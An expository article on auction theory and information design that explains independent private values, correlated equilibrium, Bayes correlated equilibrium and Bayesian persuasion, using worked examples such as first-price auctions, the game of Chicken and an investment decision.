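# Bayes correlated equilibrium and the independent-private-value assumption in auctions and Bayesian games

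## What does a model of an auction with private information have to specify?

An auction is a rule that turns people's bids for an item into a winner and a price. Economists analyse auctions with game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Bidders know different things. For example, one knows how much she would enjoy a painting, another has an expert's report on it, and neither sees the other's information. Any prediction about their bids therefore depends on an assumption about this private information. Auction theory usually assumes *independent private values*, meaning that each bidder knows what the item is worth to them and can infer nothing about the other bidders from that knowledge. A newer concept, *Bayes correlated equilibrium*, covers every outcome that could arise when the analyst assumes nothing, or only a minimum, about what the bidders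 know.

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in its *Scientific Background on the Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences* (2020), traces auction theory to William Vickrey, who in 1961 compared the common auction formats under independent private values. John Harsanyi's papers of 1967 and 1968 defined an equilibrium for games in which players hold private information. Robert Wilson used it to study items that are worth the same to every bidder, such as mineral rights. Around 1980 Paul Milgrom, partly with Robert Weber, worked out a general case that includes both Vickrey's and Wilson's.

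### The basic game and the information structure

Suppose two bidders, Ada and Ben, compete for an item in a sealed-bid first-price auction. Each submits a bid in a sealed envelope. The higher bidder wins and pays that bid, and a coin toss settles a tie. A winner who values the item at v and bids b gains v − b, and the loser gains nothing. Both bidders are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about their average gain.

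Bergemann and Morris (2019), in *Information Design*, split a situation like this into two parts. The *basic game* consists of the players, their available actions, the payoff from each combination of actions, and a probability distribution over *payoff states*, the facts on which the payoffs depend. In the example, the payoff state θ is the pair of values that Ada and Ben place on the item. The distribution over payoff states, ψ, is called the *common prior* because both players start from the same probabilities before either learns anything. In the simplest version, the two values are independent, and each is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Players with a common prior can still disagree about probabilities when they bid, but the differences must come from differences in their information and experience, as Aumann (1987) puts it in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression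 of Bayesian Rationality*.

The *information structure* specifies what Ada and Ben know when they bid, which the basic game leaves open. It lists the *signals* (also called types) that each player might privately observe, and it gives the probability π of each pair of signals in each payoff state. One information structure for the example lets each bidder see only their own value. Another lets both see both values. In a third they see nothing, so each expects the item to be worth 1/2 and is willing to outbid any offer below that, and both bid 1/2. The seller collects 1/2, the bidders gain nothing on average, and a coin toss allocates the item. The next calculation shows that the seller collects only 1/3 when each bidder knows their own value, although the rules, the item and the prior are the same.

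This sensitivity is awkward in practice because an outsider can rarely see the information structure. Bergemann and Morris (2013) stress in *Robust Predictions in Games with Incomplete Information* that this structure is in the players' minds and may have no observable counterpart.

The basic game and the information structure together make a complete game, and one can ask how people would play it. A strategy assigns an action, or a lottery over actions, to each signal a player might receive. A *Bayesian Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per player, such that each player does best given their signal and the strategies of the others. Write s for the strategies, t for the signals and u for the payoffs. Ada's part of the condition is that for each signal t_A and every alternative action a′,

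Σ ψ(θ) π(t_A, t_B | θ) u_A(s_A(t_A), s_B(t_B), θ) ≥ Σ ψ(θ) π(t_A, t_B | θ) u_A(a′, s_B(t_B), θ),

where the sums run over all payoff states and all signals that Ben might have. Dividing both sides by the probability of t_A turns them into Ada's average payoffs given what she has seen, by Bayes's rule, which is where the name comes from. With values anywhere between 0 and 1, integrals replace the sums.

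### Two bidders, independent uniform values

Now let each bidder know their own value, let the values be independent and uniform on 0 to 1, and suppose that Ben always bids half his value. Ada's value is v and she considers a bid b of at most 1/2. She wins if half of Ben's value is below b, that is, if his value is below 2b, which happens with probability 2b. Her average gain is therefore

2b × (v − b) = 2vb − 2b².

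The derivative with respect to b is 2v − 4b, which is zero at b = v/2. Bids above 1/2 are pointless, since a bid of 1/2 already wins for certain. So if Ben bids half his value, Ada's best reply is to bid half hers, and the same calculation applies to Ben. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham verify the equilibrium this way in *Bidding in First-Price Auctions*.

The check takes the answer as given. Levin (2004), in *Auction Theory*, derives it by supposing that all n bidders use the same increasing bid function b(v) and asking when no one wants to change their bid slightly. For values with distribution function F and density f, the condition is

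b′(v) = (v − b(v)) (n − 1) f(v) / F(v).

With two bidders and uniform values, this becomes v b′(v) + b(v) = v. The left side is the derivative of v × b(v), so v × b(v) = v²/2, and b(v) = v/2. With n bidders and uniform values, the same method gives b(v) = (n − 1)v/n, so bids get closer to values as the number of bidders grows. In Levin's general reading of the formula, a bidder bids the average of the highest rival value, given that it is below their own. In the two-bidder uniform case, Ben's value averages v/2 given that it is below v.

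The higher of two independent uniform values averages 2/3, and the winning bid is half of it, so the seller receives 1/3 on average. A bidder with value v wins with probability v and then gains v/2, so the bidder's expected gain is v²/2, which averages 1/6 over all values. The seller's 1/3 and the 1/6 for each of the two bidders add up to 2/3, the largest possible average total gain, because the bidder who values the item more always wins.

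### "Private" and "independent" are separate assumptions

In that calculation, Ada's average gain was her margin, v − b, times her chance of winning, 2b. Each factor depends on a different assumption. The margin is v − b whatever Ben may have observed, because Ada knows her own value and nothing he knows would change it. This is what *private values* means. The chance of winning is 2b whether Ada's value is 0.1 or 0.9, because knowing her own value doesn't help her predict Ben's. This is *independence*. *Static Applications with Incomplete Information*, a set of lecture notes published by MIT OpenCourseWare, also expresses independence as a statement about what a bidder who knows her own value believes about the other's. Together, the two assumptions are called *independent private values*, or IPV.

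People often confuse private values with independent values. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in its popular account *The quest for the perfect auction* (2020), describes private values as "entirely independent of each other". Its example, a charity auction for dinner with a celebrity, satisfies both conditions, but an auction of a painting may not. Milgrom and Weber (1982), in *A Theory of Auctions and Competitive Bidding*, list what a seller would have to believe to apply the independent-private-value assumption to a painting. For values to be private, bidders must not plan to resell the painting at an unknown price, gain prestige from other bidders' admiration, or doubt its authenticity. For values to be independent, a buyer who finds the painting particularly fine must not conclude that others will probably like it too. A buyer could easily meet every private-value condition and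 still draw that conclusion.

The opposite extreme from private values is a *common value*, where the item is worth the same to every bidder, though bidders may know that worth only imperfectly. Combining the two distinctions gives four cases.

| | Independent signals | Correlated signals |
|---|---|---|
| Private values | Dinner with a celebrity: Ada knows what the evening is worth to her, and her taste is no clue to Ben's | A painting to hang at home, never to resell: Ada knows what it is worth to her, and if she loves it she expects Ben to like it |
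| Common value | The combined cash in both bidders' wallets, when each has counted only their own | Drilling rights on one tract: each company has run its own tests for the same oil |

The wallet case is a standard example. Klemperer (1997), in *Almost Common Value Auctions*, used the "Wallet Game" as a classroom game, and *Almost common value auctions and discontinuous equilibria* sets it out formally. Each of two players sees a number between 0 and 1. The numbers are independent, and the prize is worth their sum to both players. Ada can infer nothing about Ben's number from her own, yet she would revise her estimate of the prize if she saw his.

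In the oil case the signals are correlated even if the companies test separately, because both tests respond to the same oil. Suppose that the tract is good or bad with equal probability and that each test is right three times in four, with independent errors. Before testing, Ada gives Ben's test a 1/2 chance of a good result. If her own test comes out well, she raises that probability to 5/8, and her probability that the tract is good rises to 3/4. Learning that Ben's test also came out well would raise her probability of a good tract to 9/10, and learning that it came out badly would return it to 1/2. A bidder in this position has to account for the *winner's curse*, because she tends to win when her rival's test was discouraging, and winning is therefore evidence that the tract is bad. The winner's curse could not arise in the uniform example, because Ben's signal had no bearing on Ada's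 value.

### Three things that "correlated" can mean

Much confusion about auctions with dependent information comes from using one word for three different features of a model.

*Correlation of values* is a property of the prior, and so of the basic game. If two collectors have similar tastes, a high value for one makes a high value for the other more likely. Each may still know their own value perfectly, and their signals are then correlated simply because their values are.

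*Correlation of signals given the values* is a property of the information structure. It is the link between the signals that remains once the payoff state is fixed. In Levin's example, two firms in a timber auction each estimate the quantity of wood by sampling part of the tract. If their sample areas overlap, they will tend to make the same mistake. In the oil example the errors were independent, so the signals were independent given the value but still correlated overall. In the wallet game the two numbers are independent, but anyone who knew the total could work out one wallet from the other, so the signals are perfectly dependent given the value.

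*Dependence of values on other people's signals* need not involve any correlation at all. The test is whether Ada's estimate of her own value would change if she saw Ben's signal. Levin gives a convenient family of cases in which the signals are independent and bidder i's value is

v_i = s_i + β × (sum of the others' signals), with β at most 1.

With β = 0 this is IPV, and with β = 1 and two bidders it is the wallet game. With β = 1/2, signals of 0.6 for Ada and 0.2 for Ben make the item worth 0.7 to her and 0.5 to him. Levin concedes that the formula is somewhat hard to motivate, but it shows that values can range from private to common while the signals stay independent.

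Most real items lie somewhere in between. A house buyer cares about the floor plan, which is a matter of taste, and about the resale price, about which other buyers may be better informed. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in its scientific background, covers all such cases by letting a bidder's value be any function of all bidders' signals and some common facts, such as the amount of ore in the ground. Vickrey's model is the special case with no common facts, in which each bidder's value equals their own signal and the signals are independent.

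### Correlated equilibrium

Signals can also matter when nobody is uncertain about the payoffs, because they let players coordinate. Aumann, who introduced the idea in 1974, illustrates it with the game of Chicken. Two drivers, one of them named Ada, race towards each other, and each can dare (keep going) or yield. Both know the payoffs, which are listed with Ada's first in each cell.

| | Ben dares | Ben yields |
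|---|---|---|
| Ada dares | 0, 0 | 7, 2 |
| Ada yields | 2, 7 | 6, 6 |

Without signals, the game has three Nash equilibria, which are pairs of strategies in which each player does best given the other's strategy. In two of them, one driver dares and the other yields, for payoffs of 7 and 2. In the third, each driver randomises, yielding with the probability p that makes the other indifferent between yielding and daring. Yielding brings 6p + 2(1 − p) on average and daring brings 7p. These are equal at p = 2/3, so each driver gets an average of 14/3, or about 4.67.

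Now add a mediator who draws one of three cards, each with probability 1/3. The cards read "both yield", "Ada dares, Ben yields" and "Ada yields, Ben dares". The mediator privately tells each driver their own part and nothing more. Neither gains by disobeying:

- A driver who hears "dare" knows that the other heard "yield". Daring brings 7 and yielding would bring 6.
- A driver who hears "yield" knows that the card is equally likely to be "both yield" or the one on which the other dares. Yielding brings (6 + 2)/2 = 4, and daring would bring (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5.

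Each driver's average payoff is (6 + 7 + 2)/3 = 5. No mixture of the three Nash equilibria can give both players this much, because their payoffs sum to 9 or 28/3 in those equilibria and to 10 here. The recommendations must be private. If the mediator read the card aloud and it said "both yield", each driver would expect the other to yield and would prefer to dare, getting 7 instead of 6.

A *correlated equilibrium* is any distribution σ over action profiles from which a mediator can recommend in this way without anyone gaining by disobeying. For every recommended action a_i and every alternative a_i′, the sum of u_i(a_i, a_j) σ(a_i, a_j) over the other player's actions a_j must be at least the sum of u_i(a_i′, a_j) σ(a_i, a_j). These conditions are linear in σ, so finding the best correlated equilibrium for a given purpose is a linear programming problem. In Chicken, a mediator who wants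 the highest total payoff should raise the probability of "both yield" from 1/3 to 1/2 and give the other two cards 1/4 each. Each driver then gets 5.25 on average. A driver told to yield expects 14/3 from either action, and would dare if "both yield" were any more likely.

No actual mediator is necessary. Aumann proved that if players share a common prior and each maximises their average payoff given what they know, the resulting distribution of actions is a correlated equilibrium. An outsider can therefore describe all possible behaviour without knowing where the players' signals come from. Unlike Chicken, an auction has many payoff states. *Bayes correlated equilibrium and the comparison of information structures in games* (Bergemann and Morris, 2016) extends the idea to such games by letting the mediator's recommendations depend on values that no bidder knows.

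## What is a Bayes correlated equilibrium?

In Chicken, a driver could learn something about what the other driver would do from the mediator's recommendation. When payoffs are uncertain, players can also learn about the payoffs from their recommendations. A *Bayes correlated equilibrium*, or BCE, is a rule for privately recommending actions to the players in such a game, where every player is willing to follow the recommendations. In an auction, for example, the mediator could recommend a low bid to Ada whenever Ben's value is low, even though Ada can't see Ben's value and Ben may not know it either.

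Bergemann and Morris acknowledged in 2013 that starting a definition with a mediator who has such knowledge seems contrived. They use this mediator because the resulting outcomes are exactly those that can arise in Bayesian Nash equilibrium under some information structure.

### Decision rules and obedience

A *decision rule* σ gives the probability of each action profile (one action per player) for each payoff state and signal profile. With two players, σ(a_A, a_B | t_A, t_B, θ) is the probability that the mediator recommends a_A to Ada and a_B to Ben when the payoff state is θ and their own signals are t_A and t_B. The rule satisfies *obedience* if no player gains by departing from a recommended action. Ada's part of the condition is that for each signal t_A, each recommendation a_A and each alternative a′,

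Σ ψ(θ) π(t_A, t_B | θ) σ(a_A, a_B | t_A, t_B, θ) u_A(a_A, a_B, θ) ≥ Σ ψ(θ) π(t_A, t_B | θ) σ(a_A, a_B | t_A, t_B, θ) u_A(a′, a_B, θ),

where the sums run over all payoff states, all signals that Ben might have and all recommendations that he might receive. A BCE is a decision rule that satisfies this condition for every player.

The product ψ × π × σ is the probability that a particular state, pair of signals and pair of recommendations occur together. It is the same on both sides because what Ada learns from a recommendation doesn't depend on whether she obeys it. As in the Bayesian Nash condition, Bayes's rule turns the two sides into average payoffs, now given both her signal and her recommendation. *Coarse Revenue Guarantee in First Price Auction and Beyond* (2026), a paper on bidders with correlated information about a common value, instead requires that no plan assigning a bid to each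 combination of signal and recommendation does better than obeying.

The definition is simplest when the players know nothing beyond the common prior, so no signals are needed. Oyama's (2023) lecture slides, *Bayes Correlated Equilibrium*, treat this case using ν(a, θ), the probability that state θ occurs and the players choose the actions a. A BCE must satisfy obedience and *consistency* with the prior, which means that for each state θ, the probabilities ν(a, θ) add up to ψ(θ). Consistency is required because the mediator can choose what to tell the players but can't change how often each state occurs. A decision rule σ satisfies it automatically, since ν(a, θ) = ψ(θ) σ(a | θ). If there is only one payoff state, the definition reduces to Aumann's correlated equilibrium.

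The first-price auction with uniform values gives two examples. Suppose that Ada and Ben know only the prior, and consider these decision rules:

- The mediator recommends to each bidder half of that bidder's own value. If Ada hears 0.3, she infers that her value is 0.6. Ben's bid is half of his value, so 0.3 is her best reply, as in the earlier calculation. The seller collects 1/3 on average.
- The mediator always recommends 1/2 to both. This tells them nothing, so they bid 1/2 as uninformed bidders would anyway, and the seller collects 1/2.

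Both rules are BCE of the same basic game. The first reproduces the equilibrium in which bidders know their own values, and the second reproduces the one in which they know nothing.

### Why the conditions are linear

The obedience condition is a linear inequality in the probabilities σ, because the payoffs and the prior are fixed numbers. A mixture of two BCE is therefore also a BCE. In the auction, if the mediator used the first rule with probability 1/4 and the second with probability 3/4, the seller would collect 11/24 on average. Other mixtures give every average revenue between 1/3 and 1/2.

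With finitely many players, actions and states, the solutions to such a system form a *polytope*, a bounded region with flat sides and a finite number of corners. A triangle is one example. To find the BCE with the highest revenue, the lowest total payoff or the largest value of any other average V, one solves a *linear program*:

maximise Σ V(a, θ) ν(a, θ), subject to obedience, consistency and ν(a, θ) ≥ 0.

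The maximum always occurs at one or more corners, and standard software finds it. With two players, two actions each and two states, the program has eight unknown probabilities, two consistency equations and four obedience inequalities.

Bergemann and Morris report that it is often easier to handle all information structures together than a single one. Under a fixed information structure, each player chooses separately after seeing their own signal. The probability of an action profile is then a product of the players' strategies, so the equilibrium conditions multiply unknowns by each other. The mediator's rule instead assigns a probability to the whole action profile, so the conditions don't contain these products.

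### One firm that may invest

The main example in Bergemann and Morris's survey has a single player, a firm that chooses whether to invest. The state is bad or good with equal probability. Investing pays −1 in the bad state and x = 0.55 in the good state, and not investing pays 0. Without further information the firm doesn't invest, because investing would pay (−1 + 0.55)/2 = −0.225 on average.

A decision rule consists of two numbers: p_B, the probability of a recommendation to invest in the bad state, and p_G, the same probability in the good state. A firm that hears "invest" is willing to do so if

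−(1/2) p_B + (1/2) p_G x ≥ 0, which means p_G ≥ p_B/x.

A firm told "don't invest" must also be willing to obey, which requires x(1 − p_G) ≤ 1 − p_B. Since x is below 1, the first condition implies p_G ≥ p_B, so this second condition holds automatically.

The possible outcomes therefore form a triangle in the square of all pairs (p_B, p_G). Its three corners correspond to three information structures.

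| What the firm learns | p_B | p_G | Overall probability of investing | Firm's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The state | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.275 |
| "Invest" always in the good state and 55% of the time in the bad state | 0.55 | 1 | 0.775 | 0 |

All other information structures lead to points inside the triangle or on its sides. If the firm has a test that is right four times in five, it follows the test and ends up at (0.2, 0.8). If the test were right only three times in five, following it would put the firm at (0.4, 0.6), outside the triangle. The firm would instead ignore the test and end up at (0, 0), because investing after a good result would give an expected payoff of 0.6 × 0.55 − 0.4 = −0.07.

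At the third corner, the firm invests in more than half of all bad states, which is surprising because it knows exactly how the recommendations work. Investing earns 0.55 in the good state and loses 1 in the bad state. The two states are equally likely, so a firm that always invests in the good state can cover its losses from investing in up to 55% of bad states. At that limit, the probability of a good state after hearing "invest" is 1/1.55, or about 0.645, and the firm is indifferent between investing and not. If it were told to invest in any more of the bad states, it would no longer follow the recommendation.

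### The link to Bayesian persuasion

A government that wants as much investment as possible, whatever the state, would choose the third corner. It would reveal only some of its information, since revealing all or none of it leads to less investment. This is a problem of *Bayesian persuasion*, in which one party influences another's choice by deciding what they will learn. The term comes from Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), which uses the example of a prosecutor and a judge. Both believe that the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor always wants a conviction and chooses the investigation, but must report its full result.

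With no investigation, the judge always acquits. With a perfect one, she convicts 30% of the time. The prosecutor's best investigation always gives a "guilty" result for guilty defendants and also gives it for 3/7 of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, 30 guilty and 30 innocent ones receive that result, so the judge sees even odds and convicts all 60. She does so even though she knows that 70 of the 100 are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to produce convictions, because each conviction is a correct response to the evidence.

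The solution has the same form as the third corner of the triangle. When the judge acquits, she is certain that the defendant is innocent, just as the firm that hears "don't invest" is certain that the state is bad. When she convicts, she is indifferent between the two verdicts. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that both features hold for a wide class of such problems. They also prove that the sender does just as well using only recommendations that the receiver is willing to follow. The requirement that the receiver be willing to follow them is the obedience condition for one player.

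*Information Design, Bayesian Persuasion, and Bayes Correlated Equilibrium* (Bergemann and Morris, 2016) explains that persuasion of a single receiver is the one-player case of BCE. It retells the example with a bank regulator who designs a stress test and a depositor who may withdraw money. The depositor's payoffs have the same form as the firm's, and the regulator's best test lets some insolvent banks pass.

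### Two firms

With several players, the mediator also controls how often their actions coincide. In Bergemann and Morris's extension of the investment example, two firms face the same uncertain state, and each receives an extra payoff e when both invest. A positive e makes the investments *strategic complements*, meaning that each firm has more reason to invest if the other does. A negative e makes them *strategic substitutes*. The designer wants to maximize the average number of firms that invest and doesn't care whether they invest together.

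It is enough to consider rules that treat the firms alike. If a lopsided rule were best, the same rule with the firms' names exchanged would be equally good, and so would the average of the two. Let p_B and p_G be the probabilities that a given firm invests in each state, and let r_B and r_G be the probabilities that both do. A firm that hears "invest" obeys if

p_B ≤ x p_G + e (r_B + r_G).

When e is small, the best rule has both firms invest whenever the state is good, so p_G = r_G = 1. The constraint on p_B is then p_B ≤ x + e + e r_B, and the designer's remaining choice is r_B, the probability that both firms invest in the bad state.

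If e = 0.05, more overlap relaxes the constraint. The overlap can't exceed p_B, so the best choice is r_B = p_B, which gives

p_B = (x + e)/(1 − e) = 0.60/0.95 ≈ 0.63.

Both firms always receive the same recommendation, so neither learns anything new from hearing the other's, and the designer can announce it publicly.

If e = −0.05, overlap tightens the constraint, so the designer sets r_B = 0 and the formula gives p_B = x + e = 0.50. In the bad state, the designer tells exactly one firm to invest, chosen by a coin toss. A firm told to invest assigns probability 2/3 to the good state, where the other firm also invests and the payoff is 0.50, and probability 1/3 to the bad state, where it invests alone and loses 1. Its expected payoff is exactly zero. The recommendations must be private, because a firm that saw the other had been told not to invest would know that the state was bad and would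 refuse to invest.

With these numbers, choosing the right amount of overlap helps only modestly. For e = 0.05, a designer who kept the overlap as small as possible would reach 0.61 instead of 0.63. For e = −0.05, a public announcement would yield 0.48 instead of 0.50.

The designer correlates the recommendations because doing so changes a firm's payoff from investing. Suppose that the designer fixes how often each firm invests in the bad state and varies only how often the two investments coincide. Under complementarity, each time both invest, a firm that obeyed gains an extra e. This makes the recommendation more attractive, so the designer can recommend investment slightly more often in the bad state. Under substitution, each coincidence lowers the firm's payoff, so the designer makes the investments coincide less often. Bergemann and Morris find the same pattern in applications. Public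 signals are best for the designer in a typical bank run with many depositors, where each is more willing to stay if the others stay. By contrast, firms that compete by choosing how much to produce want accurate information about demand but also want their output decisions to differ. For some parameters, their joint profit is highest when each sees its own noisy signal.

The formula p_B = x + e for substitutes holds only if two separate groups of bad states, one per firm, fit into the total probability of 1. This requires 2(x + e) ≤ 1, or e ≤ 1/2 − x, so e can be at most −0.05 in the example. Oyama gives this condition, but Bergemann and Morris's survey reverses the inequality, which would make one of the probabilities in their table negative. For a weaker effect, such as e = −0.02, the two groups must overlap. Oyama's solution then gives p_B = x/(1 − 2e) ≈ 0.53, and both firms invest in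 about 6% of bad states.

### Is there really a mediator?

Bergemann and Morris distinguish two ways to understand the mediator. In the *literal* reading, the mediator is an actual *information designer*, such as the prosecutor or the regulator, who chooses what the players learn. In the *metaphorical* reading, the mediator is only a device that an analyst uses to describe everything that could happen under any information structure.

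The literal reading requires the designer to commit to a rule before the state is realised. A government that could change its mind afterwards would recommend investment in every bad state, so the firm would stop obeying. The designer can commit without knowing the state, just as a doctor who doesn't know whether a patient is ill can choose a test whose result depends on it.

The government can also have reason to conceal information when it cares only about the firms. Suppose that each firm also gains a large amount whenever the other one invests. This changes neither firm's incentives, since a firm can't influence the other's choice. But a government that wants the highest total payoff for the two firms now wants nearly as much investment as possible, so it conceals some bad states from them. With a single player whose interests it shared, the government would reveal everything.

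A further assumption in the literal reading is that the players settle on the equilibrium that the designer prefers. Obeying is an equilibrium by definition, but others may exist alongside it. Whitmeyer (2026), in *What it is to Obey*, constructs a game in which this matters. Each of two players has two actions, one of which is that player's target, and only the designer can tell them which. A coin toss makes one player the leader and the other the follower (the names are added here for convenience). The leader gets 0 for choosing the target and −1 for missing it. The follower's payoff depends on the leader's choice:

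| | Follower chooses own target | Follower misses |
|---|---|---|
| Leader chooses own target | 0 | −1 |
| Leader misses | −2 | 1 |

If the designer reveals only the targets, each player thinks she is equally likely to be leader or follower. On average a player then gets 0 if both choose their targets or both miss, and −1 otherwise. Both choosing their targets is an equilibrium, but so is both missing, which the designer likes less. If she also reveals the roles, the leader is sure to choose her target and the follower does best to do the same, so this is the only equilibrium. A designer who worries about the worse equilibrium therefore does better by revealing more than a recommended action. Whitmeyer proves that recommendations alone are sufficient in every game with uncertain payoffs only if the designer judges each rule by the equilibrium she likes best.

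The analyst in the metaphorical reading has no such worry. An outcome belongs in the set if it is an equilibrium outcome under some information structure, and so do the outcomes of any other equilibria under that structure. Nobody has to commit to anything, either. Bergemann and Morris give the example of an economist who wants to know how volatile total output could be if firms confuse shocks to the whole economy with shocks to their own business. Finding that maximum is an information design problem even though nobody is trying to maximise volatility.

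Their survey also presents a 2015 pricing result by Bergemann, Brooks and Morris. A seller with no production costs faces a buyer whose value is 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. The seller is the only player, the price is the action, and the buyer's value is the payoff state. A seller who knows only the prior charges 2 and sells with probability 2/3, so on average the seller earns 4/3 and the buyer gains 1/3. A seller who knows the buyer's value charges that value and earns 2 on average, and the buyer gains nothing.

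Whatever other information the seller has, three limits apply to the buyer's and seller's gains. The buyer's average gain can't be negative, since nobody has to buy. The seller earns at least 4/3, because the seller can always ignore the information. The two gains can't add up to more than 2, the buyer's average value. Bergemann, Brooks and Morris proved that every division within these limits occurs under some information structure. For example, suppose the seller can tell which of three groups a buyer belongs to.

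| Share of all buyers | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| 1/6 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 1/6 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the first group, the prices 1, 2 and 3 all bring the seller 1 on average. In the second group, the prices 2 and 3 both bring 2. If the seller charges the lowest of these prices in each group, every buyer buys, and buyers gain 2/3 on average. If the seller charges the highest, buyers gain nothing. The seller earns 4/3 on average either way.

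A real designer who wanted to help buyers in this way would have to know each buyer's value, and buyers who understood the scheme would all claim to have low values. But the result describes what could happen, whether or not anyone designs the seller's information. An outsider who knows how values are distributed, but not what the seller knows about individual buyers, can conclude only that the average buyer gains between 0 and 2/3.

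## How does Bayes correlated equilibrium generalise Bayesian Nash equilibrium?

In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium (BNE), players act only on what they themselves have seen. To check that every such equilibrium is also a BCE, suppose that Ada chooses action a_A with probability s_A(a_A | t_A) after seeing signal t_A, and that Ben's strategy s_B works the same way. Now let the mediator run both lotteries and recommend the results. The decision rule is

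σ(a_A, a_B | t_A, t_B, θ) = s_A(a_A | t_A) × s_B(a_B | t_B).

Once Ada has seen t_A, her recommendation is the result of a lottery she could have run herself, so she learns nothing more from it about the state or about Ben. She was already willing to choose any action her strategy might produce, so she obeys, and Ben obeys for the same reason.

A BNE requires the product form in addition to obedience. In the product form, the state θ doesn't appear, Ben's signal doesn't affect Ada's action, and the two lotteries are independent. A BCE need not satisfy any of these restrictions. In the earlier examples, the mediator made the firm's investment depend on the state and Ada's bid depend on Ben's value, and the cards in Chicken correlated the drivers' actions.

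### The equivalence theorem

Players could behave in these ways without any mediator if they had information beyond the signals in the analyst's model. (G, S) denotes a basic game G with information structure S. An *expansion* of S gives each player a private message in addition to their signal in S. The messages m_A and m_B occur together with probability φ(m_A, m_B | t_A, t_B, θ), so Ada's message can be informative about the state, Ben's signal and Ben's message. Bergemann and Morris proved in 2016 that a decision rule σ is a BCE of (G, S) if and only if some expansion of S has a BNE that produces σ.

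"Produces" has an exact meaning here. In the expanded game, Ada's strategy b_A(a_A | t_A, m_A) can depend on both her signal and her message, and so can Ben's. Together they produce the rule

σ(a_A, a_B | t_A, t_B, θ) = Σ φ(m_A, m_B | t_A, t_B, θ) b_A(a_A | t_A, m_A) b_B(a_B | t_B, m_B),

where the sum runs over all pairs of messages.

We can turn a BCE σ into a BNE by treating its recommendations as extra signals. Let each player's possible messages be their possible actions, and set φ = σ. Suppose Ben plays whatever action his message names. Ada, who has seen t_A and the message a_A, then knows exactly what she would know if a mediator had recommended a_A. Because σ is a BCE, the obedience condition holds, so she is willing to play a_A. The same is true of Ben, so following the messages is a BNE, and it produces σ.

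The other direction takes one more step, because the messages in an expansion can be much more detailed than a recommended action. Start with a BNE of the expanded game. If Ada might choose a_A after seeing t_A and m_A, then a_A must be a best reply:

Σ ψ(θ) π(t_A, t_B | θ) φ(m_A, m_B | t_A, t_B, θ) b_B(a_B | t_B, m_B) [u_A(a_A, a_B, θ) − u_A(a′, a_B, θ)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over states and over Ben's signals, messages and actions. Multiply this inequality by b_A(a_A | t_A, m_A), the probability that she chooses a_A after that message. Messages after which she never chooses a_A then contribute zero. Finally, add up the inequalities for all of Ada's messages m_A. By the definition of σ, the probabilities φ, b_A and b_B combine into σ(a_A, a_B | t_A, t_B, θ), and the result is Ada's obedience condition, with both payoffs collected on the left. The same steps work for Ben, which completes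 the proof.

To illustrate the adding-up step, suppose the firm in the investment example sees a credit rating. The firm earns 0.55 in the good state and loses 1 in the bad one.

| Rating | Probability in good state | Probability in bad state | Contribution to average payoff if the firm invests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 0.5 | 0.1 | (0.275 − 0.1)/2 = 0.0875 |
| Fair | 0.4 | 0.2 | (0.22 − 0.2)/2 = 0.01 |
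| Poor | 0.1 | 0.7 | (0.055 − 0.7)/2 = −0.3225 |

The firm invests after both "excellent" and "fair". If a mediator replaced both ratings with the single message "invest", investing would contribute 0.0875 + 0.01 = 0.0975, so the firm would still invest. In general, someone who would choose an action after each of several messages would also choose it after learning only that one of them had arrived. Merging the messages hides the difference between "excellent" and "fair", which the firm wasn't using.

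An analyst therefore never needs more messages per player than that player has actions, however elaborate the players' real sources of information are. *Inference on Auctions with Weak Assumptions on Information* (2017) states the theorem for the joint distribution of payoff states, signals and actions, not just for the frequencies of actions, and this form suits the study of bidding data.

### Why knowing more leaves fewer possibilities

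If S′ is an expansion of S, every expansion of S′ is also an expansion of S, since expanding only adds messages. By the theorem, every outcome that is possible when players start from S′ is therefore possible when they start from S. The reverse can fail, because better-informed players can refuse recommendations they would otherwise have followed. In the first-price auction, "both bid 0.5" stops being a BCE once the bidders know their own values, because a bidder who values the item at 0.3 won't bid 0.5. The rule under which each bids half their value is still a BCE.

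The investment example shows how quickly the set shrinks. Following Bergemann and Morris, suppose that the firm has its own test, which is right with probability q in either state, and that a mediator who can see the result may tell it more. The firm can always ignore the mediator. If it invests only after a good result, it earns x in a fraction q of good states and loses 1 in a fraction 1 − q of bad states. That beats never investing only if qx > 1 − q, which means

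q > 1/(1 + x) ≈ 0.645 for x = 0.55.

With a less accurate test, the firm wouldn't invest after either result, and the possible pairs (p_B, p_G) are the same as for a firm that knows nothing. Above the threshold, the firm must earn at least as much by obeying as by relying on its test alone. This requires x p_G − p_B ≥ xq − (1 − q), or

p_G ≥ q − (1 − q)/x + p_B/x.

The possible outcomes again form a triangle, which contracts towards the fully informed choice (0, 1) as q rises.

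| Accuracy of the firm's test, q | Lowest possible p_G | Highest possible p_B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or 0.6 | 0 | 0.55 |
| 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.465 |
| 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.155 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the row for q = 0.8, the firm invests in 80% of good states if it relies on its own test, but extra information can reduce this to 44%. Suppose the mediator recommends against investing whenever the state or the test result is bad, and in 45% of cases where both are good. A firm that sees a good result and hears "don't invest" is indifferent, so it obeys. It misses more good opportunities than before but no longer invests in any bad state, and its average payoff is 0.12 with or without the extra information.

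### Comparing what several players know

A firm whose test is right 80% of the time knows more than one whose test is right 70% of the time, because it could imitate the weaker test by reversing its own result with probability 1/6 (0.8 × 5/6 + 0.2 × 1/6 = 0.7). The statistician David Blackwell formalised this idea in the early 1950s. One experiment is *sufficient* for another if adding noise to its result reproduces the other. Blackwell proved that this holds exactly when, in every decision problem, a decision-maker using the first experiment can achieve every joint distribution of states and actions that is achievable with the second. Bergemann and Morris added a third equivalent condition, that in every decision problem, every BCE under the first experiment is also a BCE under the second.

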